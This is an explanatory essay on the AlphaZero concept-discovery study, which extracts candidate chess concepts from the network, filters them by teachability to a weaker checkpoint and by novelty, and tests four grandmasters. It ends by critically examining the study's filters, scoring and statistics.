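# Teachability to Human Experts as a Test of Novel Machine Concepts

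## AlphaZero, its internal concepts and the question they raise

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any person. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It learned all three games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, which makes it a natural place to look for chess knowledge that people lack.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings and kept those that a weaker copy of the program could learn. They then tested whether four grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) could learn them too.

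A concept inside a neural network is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether they represent an idea or noise. Trying to teach the concept to human experts is one way to test this. If an expert studies some examples and then finds better moves in new positions, the expert has presumably learned something from the machine. It takes more work to establish what the expert learned and whether it was new.

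### How AlphaZero learned chess

Chess programs were beating world champions twenty years before AlphaZero, but they relied on human knowledge. Stockfish, the engine DeepMind chose as AlphaZero's opponent, scored a position using handwritten features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results, and searched through millions of positions a second for the best outcome. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the handwritten features with a neural network and gave it only the rules of the game.

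Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move, which in effect gives a shortlist of moves worth considering. It also predicts how the game will end, as a single number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

The other part of AlphaZero is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that lead to positions with a high forecast, and that the search has not yet visited often. Each sequence of future moves it explores is called a rollout. When the search stops, AlphaZero prefers the moves that the search visited most.

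In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the longer preprint of the grandmaster study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero's combination of network and search to a strong player who notices what matters in the position, picks a couple of candidate moves, then calculates where each one leads. The comparison is loose, but it explains why they wanted a method that draws on both the network and the search, since a chess plan shows up in the calculation as well as in the first impression.

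Training ties the two parts together. The network begins with random settings, and AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves by search. At the end the rules settle the result, r. Gradient descent, a procedure that nudges the network's settings in whatever direction reduces its error, then lowers the quantity

(r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's forecast, p its move probabilities, π the probabilities that the search arrived at, and θ the network's settings. The squared difference shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the actual result. The term with the logarithm shrinks as the network's first guesses come to resemble the conclusions of the search. (The remaining term, with its constant c, keeps the settings from growing too large.) So the network learns to guess at once what previously took a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

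Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018) that training took about nine hours for chess. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. Chess players' relative strength is expressed in Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses; a lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of about 64% of the available game points. AlphaZero searched only about 60 thousand positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish. To win while examining a thousandth as many positions, it must have had considerable knowledge about which ones were worth examining.

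### Activations, and why a direction might be a concept

That knowledge is somewhere in the network, but not in a form a chess player could read. Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are its activations. In the version of AlphaZero that Schut and colleagues studied, a position enters as 7,616 numbers, passes through a main body of 19 blocks and comes out as 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. From these, one branch computes the move probabilities and another the forecast.

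If those 16,384 numbers are treated as coordinates, each chess position is a point in a 16,384-dimensional space. A concept might then correspond to a direction in that space. One example is king safety, the idea that a king behind its own pawns is harder to attack than a king in the open. Suppose a researcher records the activations for a thousand positions with a safe king and a thousand with an exposed one. The safe-king positions may lie consistently further along some direction than the exposed-king positions. If so, how far a new position lies along that direction gives an estimate of how safe its king is, and the direction can stand for the concept.

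Such a direction is a concept vector. If w is the direction and z the activations for a position, the score is the inner product w · z, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

The method assumes that a single direction can represent each concept, which is not guaranteed. Schut and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but defend it on the grounds that researchers have used it to recover a wide range of complex concepts from many networks. The method would miss any concept that AlphaZero encodes in a more complicated way.

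### Human concepts in a network with no human teacher

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already searched for such directions on a large scale. They took positions from 100,000 human games and automatically labelled each one with familiar concepts. These were Stockfish's scores for features such as king safety, mobility and threats, plus 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations that best approximates the label, and tested it on held-out positions. They repeated this for every layer, and for snapshots of the network from the start of training up to a million steps.

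The probes found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. For a typical concept, they did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network. They continued to do poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved rapidly. AlphaZero cannot have learned these concepts from people, because it was not trained on human games.

McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's forecast. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space already contributed to the prediction at 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility contributed substantially only from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between snapshots of the network before seeing any of these results. He also judged that the main change between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in how the network handled king safety in unbalanced positions.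 His agreement is useful because a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it. For instance, the probes recovered Stockfish's score for material imbalance from the early layers, but that score contributed almost nothing to the forecast.

A more basic limit is that a probe needs labels, and the labels came from people. McGrath and colleagues could find king safety because somebody had already written a formula for it. No probe of this kind can find a concept that nobody has named. Their results hinted that there was more to find. For many concepts, probe accuracy levelled off about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things outside the list. When they broke the activations into components without using labels, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.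 They closed by asking, "Can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?"

Much of the later research on chess networks still relies on what people can recognise. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) lists some of the findings: Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that a model trained only on written lists of moves represents the board, and Jenner and colleagues showed in the same year that Leela, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero, has learned to look ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined features inside a strong chess network using explicit chess rules and three players' scores of how consistent and complex the features were. These checks are sensible, but a feature that tracked something no player had ever thought of might well do badly on them.

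### What the machine knows and people do not

Schut and colleagues use sets to describe the problem. H contains human concepts, knowledge, and the abilities that come with them, and M contains the same for a machine. The overlap, M∩H, contains what the two share, such as king safety, and is where probing for human concepts works. H−M contains what only humans have, while M−H, the set the researchers wanted to access, contains what only the machine has.

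Their standard example comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match. The move is a slightly awkward example of a concept, because everyone can see it but nobody has identified the general idea behind it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, still described that idea as not yet understood. Chess is better suited to a systematic search, because centuries of play give a fair estimate of H and the quality of a chess idea is comparatively easy to check.

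M−H includes more than ideas with no human precedent. Schut and colleagues list three ways a machine might outdo people: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge", so a familiar sacrifice in an unfamiliar setting can belong to M−H too. The sets are also less sharply separated than the notation implies. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts machines and humans seem to share would differ on careful inspection. AlphaZero's concept of king safety, for example, would then not quite match a grandmaster's.

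The hypothesis of the AlphaZero study is that M−H exists and that humans can be taught it. Superhuman play does not establish that M−H exists, since a machine might win by calculation alone. Successful experiments can show that people can learn some of M−H, but not that they can learn all of it. To give themselves the best chance, the researchers chose top grandmasters, because parts of M−H might fall within such players' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

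Hewitt and colleagues later described the concepts as "alien, but learnable", using "alien" loosely. In the strict sense, an alien concept is a distinction that no human could learn, however it was taught, so a concept that a grandmaster has learned is not alien.

### A definition with teaching built in

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" here means information that helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that the information is minimal, with nothing irrelevant included. Their example is a beak. A person who understands what a beak is can identify beaks in birds without knowing anything about plumage.

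The researchers acknowledge that there are many ways to make this definition measurable. They chose to show that the concept can be passed to another agent and help that agent solve a task. In both the 2023 preprint and the 2025 paper, they describe being teachable to "another AI agent or person" as a key aspect of a concept.

The working definition of a concept already includes teachability. If AlphaZero relied on a pattern that improved its play but that no other agent could learn, that pattern would not be a concept under this definition, or at least nobody could show that it was, though people might still call it one in ordinary speech. The study could therefore discover who is able to learn AlphaZero's concepts, but not that concepts are teachable, because it assumed that from the start.

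The definition allows the student to be any other "AI agent or person", though the two may learn very differently. Another network with AlphaZero's architecture and part of its training might easily learn a pattern that no person could. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching an AI agent may be inherently different from teaching people.

### The machine filter and the human check

The study used both machine and human learners, at different stages and for different purposes. The machine learner was a student network, an earlier and weaker training checkpoint of AlphaZero. The researchers trained it on prototypes, which are chess positions that exemplify a concept vector. Each prototype was a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution. If the student then did better on prototypes of the same concept that it had not trained on, the concept had machine teachability. The researchers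 discarded candidates that failed this test. They separately filtered candidates for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

The grandmasters saw puzzles only after this, for what Schut and colleagues call "final validation". They checked a handful of concepts that had already passed the machine's test. This step tested human learnability, meaning whether a person can acquire a concept, which always depends on the person, the teaching method and the time allowed. The grandmasters' results did not determine which concepts reached this step, although the study is commonly described as if they did.

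The distinction matters for both questions the experiment raises. The first is whether learning by human experts confirms that a machine concept is new. A grandmaster who improves has shown that they could learn something, but people also improve when reminded of an old idea they had neglected. The second is whether requiring such learning rules out in advance any concept that people could never grasp. If it does, the accepted concepts are learnable partly because the test selected for that, and their learnability may reveal little about AlphaZero's other concepts.

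## How candidate concepts were extracted and filtered

Schut and colleagues started with a few thousand chess positions and fitted a concept vector to each. They then applied the filters for machine teachability and novelty. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives the clearest account of the order of these steps.

### Choosing the positions

The researchers wanted concepts that people lack, so they searched AlphaZero's own games. AlphaZero always plays the same moves from the same starting position, at least on the same hardware. To get variety, they had it play 1,308 games against itself from many openings in a standard chess encyclopedia.

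Most positions in those games don't require unusual play. To find the ones that might, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in training. One was 75 Elo points weaker, so the stronger version would be expected to take about 61% of the points between them. They kept positions where the two versions favoured different moves. Schut adds that the disagreement also had to change the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions, about three per game.

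Both versions already played better than any person, so anything only the stronger one had learned has a fair chance of being unknown to humans. But AlphaZero had no teacher, and it could easily discover late in training an idea that human players have used for a century. The researchers accept this, so they added a separate filter for novelty.

### Comparing a chosen plan with a rejected one

For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and took the rollout it preferred and another it rated as clearly worse. If there was a reason for this preference, some concept should be more strongly present along the preferred rollout than along the other.

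AlphaZero might also choose a plan to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, rather than to achieve something, such as more active pieces. The concept should then be weaker along the chosen rollout, so Schut and colleagues reversed the comparison. Sometimes there is no reason for the choice because the two rollouts are about equally good. To exclude such cases, the researchers required a minimum gap between the rollouts of 0.20 in the forecast, 10% in the number of visits by the search, or both.

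The researchers followed each rollout for five or ten steps. They also used rejected rollouts that branched off after AlphaZero had played a move or two of its chosen plan. These extra comparisons make a vector less likely to fit by accident or to mix unrelated ideas.

The concept vector depends a good deal on which rejected rollout the researchers use. If the rejected rollout contains a blunder that loses the queen, the most obvious difference between the two plans is the missing queen, and the vector may represent only that. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied the same contrast to the open engine Leela and warned that how the rejected rollouts were sampled might have biased the results.

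### Fitting a vector

Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step t of the chosen rollout, and z⁻ₜ its activations at the same step of the rejected one. The researchers look for the concept vector w that solves this problem:

minimise ‖w‖₁ such that w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The inequality requires the chosen rollout to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in w. Minimising it tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which is how the researchers meet their requirement that a concept be minimal.

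As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of w is zero. Every position then scores zero, all the inequalities hold, and the norm is as small as it can be. The vectors in the study were not zero, so the actual computation must have ruled this solution out. A common way to do so is to require the chosen rollout to score higher by a fixed margin, such as 1.

Here is a tiny case with that margin. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the rollouts last two steps. At step one the activations are (3, 1) on the chosen rollout and (1, 2) on the rejected one. At step two they are (4, 2) and (2, 1). Subtracting gives differences of (2, −1) and (2, 1), so the two entries of w must satisfy

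2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

The vector (1, 1) satisfies both inequalities with a norm of 2, but (0.5, 0) also satisfies them and has a norm of only 0.5. This is the smallest possible norm, because adding the two inequalities gives 4w₁ ≥ 2, so w₁ must be at least 0.5. The second neuron gets zero weight because it was more active on the rejected rollout at step one and on the chosen rollout at step two, so its activity does not consistently indicate which plan AlphaZero preferred.

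The problem is convex, which means roughly that the space of possible answers is shaped like a single bowl. A standard solver can therefore find the best answer without getting stuck in a worse one.

A solver will find a vector for almost any pair of rollouts, whether or not there was an idea behind AlphaZero's choice, because there are far more unknowns than inequalities. A real layer has up to 16,384 neurons, while a ten-step rollout and its handful of rejected alternatives supply a few dozen inequalities at most.

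The evidence that the method works is better for concepts that are already known. Schut fitted vectors to labelled human concepts and checked whether the inequalities held on positions not used in the fitting. With a random vector, they would hold about half the time. In the two layers that the researchers later searched for new concepts, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 90% to 92% for strategic themes from a set of chess puzzles, and 76% or 77% for Stockfish's concepts. For the piece concepts, as few as ten examples were often enough to get close to the full accuracy.

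Schut also tested whether the vectors affect play. She nudged the network's activations slightly in the direction of a strategic theme, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The vectors that had done best on held-out positions produced the largest gains. So the method can find directions that AlphaZero uses, at least when it has a set of positions that someone has already grouped by concept. Each new candidate, however, came from a single position and had no label. The researchers expected many of them to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

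### Teaching a weaker network

To test a candidate concept, the researchers first needed more examples of it, called prototypes. They ran the search on 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those where the candidate vector scored the chosen rollout at least as high as the rejected one at every step.

In one prototype that Schut and colleagues describe, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

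Even a meaningless vector would have prototypes. If a random vector had an even chance of passing each of five steps, and the steps were independent, it would pass all five on one position in 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. The true number would probably be higher, because successive positions in a game resemble each other. Having prototypes is therefore no evidence that a vector represents a concept. For that, the prototypes must have something in common that another player could learn.

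The student network had to play chess competently without having learned the concept. The researchers tested this by measuring how often its top move matched AlphaZero's on the concept's prototypes. For each concept, they chose the latest checkpoint that matched on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, which gave them the most trained student that still usually got the concept's positions wrong.

They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On each training prototype, they adjusted the student to bring its move probabilities closer to those of AlphaZero, the teacher. The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

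KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to move a, q(a) is the student's probability for the same move, and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose there are two moves, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then about 0.83. If training shifts the student to 0.7 and 0.3, it falls to about 0.03, and it would reach zero if the two agreed exactly.

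The student trained on the positions that the concept vector selected and the teacher's ranking of moves in them, but it never received the vector itself. The researchers then counted how often the student's top move matched the teacher's on the test prototypes. The student had not trained on these positions, so it could not succeed by memorising the answers.

Schut plots results for six concepts, using a student from 16,000 steps into AlphaZero's training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student matched the teacher about as often as checkpoints with 64,000 to 256,000 steps of self-play training did.

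The student learned quickly, but it still had a lot to learn. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human concepts and found that many became easy to detect only after about 32,000 training steps. If the two training runs were similar, a student from step 16,000 had not yet mastered much of ordinary chess, and it could have improved by picking up ideas that any club player knows. Machine teachability is evidence that the prototypes share something learnable, but it doesn't show that what they share is advanced, let alone new.

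### The control with random positions

Almost any lesson from a far stronger teacher should help a weak student. To separate this general benefit from learning the concept, the researchers taught another version of the student with random positions from AlphaZero's games, again using AlphaZero's preferences as the answers. They tested both versions on prototypes of the concept and on random positions.

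The student trained on prototypes improved more on the concept than the student trained on random positions, as the researchers had hoped. It also improved more on random positions, which is harder to interpret, because if the prototypes taught one narrow idea, training on random positions should have prepared a student better for that test. Perhaps the concepts are useful in many kinds of positions. Or perhaps the prototypes were better teaching material, say because the right move in them was clearer or more instructive, and the student would have gained from them regardless of what they had in common.

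A control that chose prototypes with a meaningless vector would help to decide between these explanations, because the positions would go through the same selection procedure without a concept behind them. The preprint's appendix describes a control with random vectors, and Schut and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that a random vector would lead to no improvement. This counts in favour of the concepts, and they should have discussed it at greater length.

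### What the 97.6% counts

The researchers chose as the student the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 20%, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". This selection came before any teaching, so the figure is not the share of candidates that the student failed to learn.

There are at least two possibilities. The researchers may have taught all the candidates and dropped those on which the student did not improve enough. Or they may have dropped most candidates without teaching them, because they could find no suitable student that was ignorant of the concept. They wanted a student that understood chess, and for many candidates, every checkpoint that played reasonable chess may already have found more than a fifth of the moves. A network at the very start of training should nearly always be ignorant enough, since it picks moves more or less at random and would seldom agree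 with AlphaZero, but it would not understand chess.

The appendix to the preprint by Schut and colleagues does not explain what the 97.6% figure counts, and Schut repeats the sentence in her thesis without clarifying it. The wording suggests that these candidates were not taught. But the researchers then refer to the concepts "remaining after teachability-based filtering", which suggests that 97.6% is the total rejected across the whole stage, for whatever reason.

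If the student tried and failed to learn the rejected candidates, they were probably noise or ideas too hard for that student. If there was no student who didn't already know them, they were probably basic chess that AlphaZero had learned early, and the study never tested whether they were teachable. Only in the first case would the figure be much use for judging how strongly the study selected for learnable concepts. In either case, it is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that cannot be taught.

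It's also unclear what the 97.6% is a percentage of. If each of the 3,974 positions produced one candidate, about 95 would remain per layer, but Schut and colleagues plot novelty scores for 120 concepts from a single layer. Either some positions produced more than one candidate, or the plot includes candidates that had not passed the teaching test.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

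Before fitting any vectors, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to decide which layers to search. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and passed both sets through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper have a rank of at most two, however many there are, because two directions can be combined to make all the others.

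| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (forecast branch) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (forecast branch) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (move branch) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have a rank of 8,269, about 5% higher than the human games' rank of 7,857, so at least 412 independent directions occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. Greater variety in the raw positions does not seem to explain this, because the human games have a slightly higher rank at the input. Based on this comparison, the researchers searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23. They also treat it as evidence that M−H exists.

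The rank comparison is at best suggestive evidence for M−H. Rank counts every direction equally, even those the activations barely use, and an extra direction need not correspond to any idea about chess. The network was also trained on AlphaZero's games and not on human ones, so it may draw finer distinctions among positions like those in its training games, including distinctions that don't improve its play.

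The novelty score applies a similar comparison to individual concepts. For each set of games, the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds perpendicular directions in a set of data and ranks them by how much of the data they account for. They took the first k directions from the human games, h₁ to hₖ, and the first k from AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. Then they measured how closely each set could reconstruct the concept vector w:

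novelty score = min ‖w − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖w − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each sum combines the k directions, with the weights β or γ chosen to bring it as close to w as possible. The score is the error left by the human directions minus the error left by AlphaZero's. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions fit the concept better.

Suppose a concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and k is 1, with (1, 0) as the one direction from human games and (0, 1) as the one from AlphaZero's games. The closest approximation along the human direction is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The closest along AlphaZero's direction is (0, 0.8), which leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the concept passes. A concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) would score −0.28 and fail.

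The researchers used the same k for both sets of games, because otherwise the set with the higher rank would have had an advantage. They repeated the calculation for various values of k and accepted a concept only if its score was positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability stage and 17 or 18 passed both stages.

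The filter accepts any concept whose score is positive at every k, however small the score. A concept that human games reconstruct almost as well as AlphaZero's would therefore pass if the small difference always favored AlphaZero's games. The researchers had also fitted the candidates to activations from AlphaZero's games, which made them more likely to pass, so it's not surprising that nearly three-quarters did. A direction that is rare in human games may still represent an idea that human players know.

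### Screening the puzzles

The surviving concepts still had to be turned into puzzles, and not every prototype makes a good one. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues describe screening individual positions further, keeping only those where AlphaZero's evaluation was reliable and the expected outcome was stable. AlphaZero's move would serve as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who found a better move would have been marked wrong.

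They also excluded positions covered by endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left on the board. Computers have already solved these positions, so AlphaZero's evaluations of them add nothing.

Finally, they kept only positions where a checkpoint from 512,000 steps into training chose a different move from the final AlphaZero. That checkpoint had trained 32 times as long as the 16,000-step student in Schut's plots, so the puzzles were likely to be very hard, for reasons that might have little to do with the concept they were supposed to illustrate. A grandmaster could understand the concept and still fail a puzzle, or solve it by calculation without noticing the concept.

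## What the grandmaster experiment measured and found

Four grandmasters attempted the puzzles: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title, though Gukesh won his in 2024, after the experiment. Schut and colleagues thank them by name in the preprint but keep their individual results anonymous. Kramnik had already helped McGrath and colleagues study AlphaZero, so at least one of the four knew its style well.

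### Five hours of chess at home

The experiment had three phases. In Phase 1, the researchers sent each grandmaster 12 or 16 puzzles to solve at home and asked them to spend two hours on the set, which allows at most ten minutes per puzzle. The players wrote down their chosen move, or a ranked list of candidates, and their thoughts about the position. The researchers told them that the side to move might be better, equal or worse, and that a position might require exact calculation or only a general plan.

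In Phase 2 the grandmasters spent an hour studying AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles. They saw the continuation that its search had visited most, along with its second and third choices for the first few moves, but no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues left explanations out because any method of generating them could have introduced errors of its own.

In Phase 3, the grandmasters spent another two hours solving new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier.

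Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers never labelled the puzzles by concept, so a player with 12 puzzles had to work out which four belonged together as well as the idea they shared. Schut and colleagues compare their method to the usual practice of giving chess students a set of puzzles on one theme, but those students normally know that there is a theme.

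The study tested 13 concepts in all, which Schut says were 10% of those found. That implies a total of about 130, close to the 139 that would survive both filters if each of the 3,974 starting positions had produced one candidate in each of the two layers.

Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts. The researchers preferred to cover more concepts because they couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn. Each concept therefore had only one human student, so a failure could mean that the concept was too hard or that the student had a bad day.

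If a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move but gave incorrect reasoning, the researchers marked the answer wrong, which makes lucky guesses less of a problem. However, a player could still earn the point by finding the first move of a plan while missing a later part of it.

AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect answer key, because on some puzzles a grandmaster could play a different, sensible move and get no credit. In one drawn position that Schut describes, AlphaZero makes a pawn move that forces the draw at once. The grandmaster pointed out that Black could play on without any risk and give White a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent will play as well as it does, so it has no basis for ranking one drawing move above another. In a second drawn position, several moves were about equally good, and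 Schut lists the puzzle as a shortcoming of the selection method.

### The scores

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles in Phase 3 than in Phase 1.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 (0%) | 5/12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4/12 (33%) | 7/12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3/12 (25%) | 5/12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6/16 (38%) | 7/15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) | +22 |

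Schut and colleagues report the counts for each player but not the totals in the bottom row. They give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16 but not for 7 out of 15.

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues took this to suggest that people could learn most of the concepts. They called the result a proof of concept and described the human study as "preliminary" in their abstract.

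### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One grandmaster solved none of the four Phase 1 puzzles on one concept, then two of four in Phase 3. In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it.

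AlphaZero's line leaves White's pieces where they would have been after the grandmaster's move, and it is again Black's turn. The only difference is that Black has a pawn on h6 instead of h7. This helps White because Black is about to castle, which will put the king behind that pawn, and the pawn cannot move back. White can advance pawns against it to open lines towards the king.

In one possible continuation, Black castles, the two sides exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to uncover a bishop's attack on the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White still stands better because the black pawn on h6 leaves Black's king so exposed, but would be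 losing if that pawn were still on h7.

After seeing AlphaZero's answer, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why the pawn on h6 was a weakness. Schut considers the queen sacrifice the potentially novel part, but it appears neither in the grandmaster's quoted comments nor in the line of AlphaZero's calculations that she prints beside the puzzle.

In Phase 3 the same grandmaster found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn. In another puzzle they found one that discourages White from advancing a pawn. Schut describes the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with an element of exploiting tactical weaknesses, but this description covers a great deal of good chess. A strong player could find both moves without having learned anything from the bishop on g5, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately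 clear what the puzzles have in common. They also measured which familiar concepts tend to appear in the same positions. The strongest links were with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrows the concept down only a little.

It is equally hard to know what the grandmaster lacked in Phase 1. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses the bishop puzzle to question how much the players learned. It argues that strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later on. They may also find it harder to weigh several ideas against each other than to think of them. If so, the grandmaster lost the point through weaker calculation, not ignorance of the concept.

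One of Schut's examples fits this account. AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board in a position where its king could come under attack, because it has calculated that the attack fails. The grandmaster chose differently and later said the decisive defensive idea was hard to spot. Schut attributes the difference to AlphaZero's greater capacity to calculate, which it cannot pass on to a person.

A second concept on which a grandmaster gained two puzzles concerns controlling the centre with unusual piece moves. In one of its Phase 3 puzzles, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move, which pulls a knight back from the centre so that a pawn can advance there. They missed AlphaZero's later idea of moving the other knight back to its starting square, but liked it when they saw it.

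### A pawn advance that the grandmaster rejected

Another concept involves playing for space while behind in material. Space is roughly the area of the board that a player's pawns control, and having more of it gives the pieces more room to move. In one Phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down, and AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king instead of trying to win back the lost pawn. The grandmaster chose the same move and understood the general plan, but overlooked a quiet queen move that supports the advance. White doesn't need to hurry because Black has no active plan.

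In Phase 3, the grandmaster faced another position in which Black had extra material. AlphaZero pushes a pawn up the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the material by replying with a rook move. AlphaZero's calculations include the same reply, but it evaluates the rook as badly placed on its new square, so White keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's pawns.

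The grandmaster had therefore seen both AlphaZero's move and the main reply to it. The disagreement was over whether White's activity was worth more than Black's extra material, which is the judgment the concept was supposed to convey. Schut concludes that the grandmaster probably did not learn the concept, and suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

Schut observed that in Phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments without playing it. She suspects that they had learned the concept but fell back on more familiar strategies when choosing a move. If so, the scores understate what they learned. But they may also have considered and rejected AlphaZero's moves in Phase 1, so the comments are useful evidence only if someone counts these mentions in both phases.

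### How much of the gain could be luck

The rise from 25% to 47% is large, but it is based on 103 answers from four people. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but answers from the same person or on the same concept are likely to be related.

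A more cautious calculation uses only the direction of change for each concept. Performance changed on ten concepts, improving on eight and worsening on two. If improvement and decline had been equally likely for each, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The same test applied to the four grandmasters, all of whom improved, gives 12.5%, the lowest value possible with four people.

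Schut and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples. The average is consistent with the table, since 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error is not.

To see why, consider what the 13 changes could have been. Each is a whole number of puzzles. Eight are positive, three are zero, two are negative, and together they add up to 11. The changes vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed the same and two lost one. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

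sum of squared distances from the average = 25 − 11²/13 ≈ 15.7

standard error = √(15.7/12) / √13 ≈ 0.32

No set of changes that fits the counts gives a standard error below about 0.32, so the reported 0.12 is less than half the smallest possible value. Schut repeats the 0.12 in her thesis without showing how she calculated it. Somebody may have left out the final square root, since the square of 0.32 is 0.10 and slightly more varied changes would raise the square to about 0.12.

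With the published standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven times its standard error, and luck would be a very poor explanation. With the corrected standard error of 0.32, it is less than three times, for a p-value of about 0.02. Some other sets of changes that fit the counts would give a p-value above 0.05. The gain is probably not all luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies.

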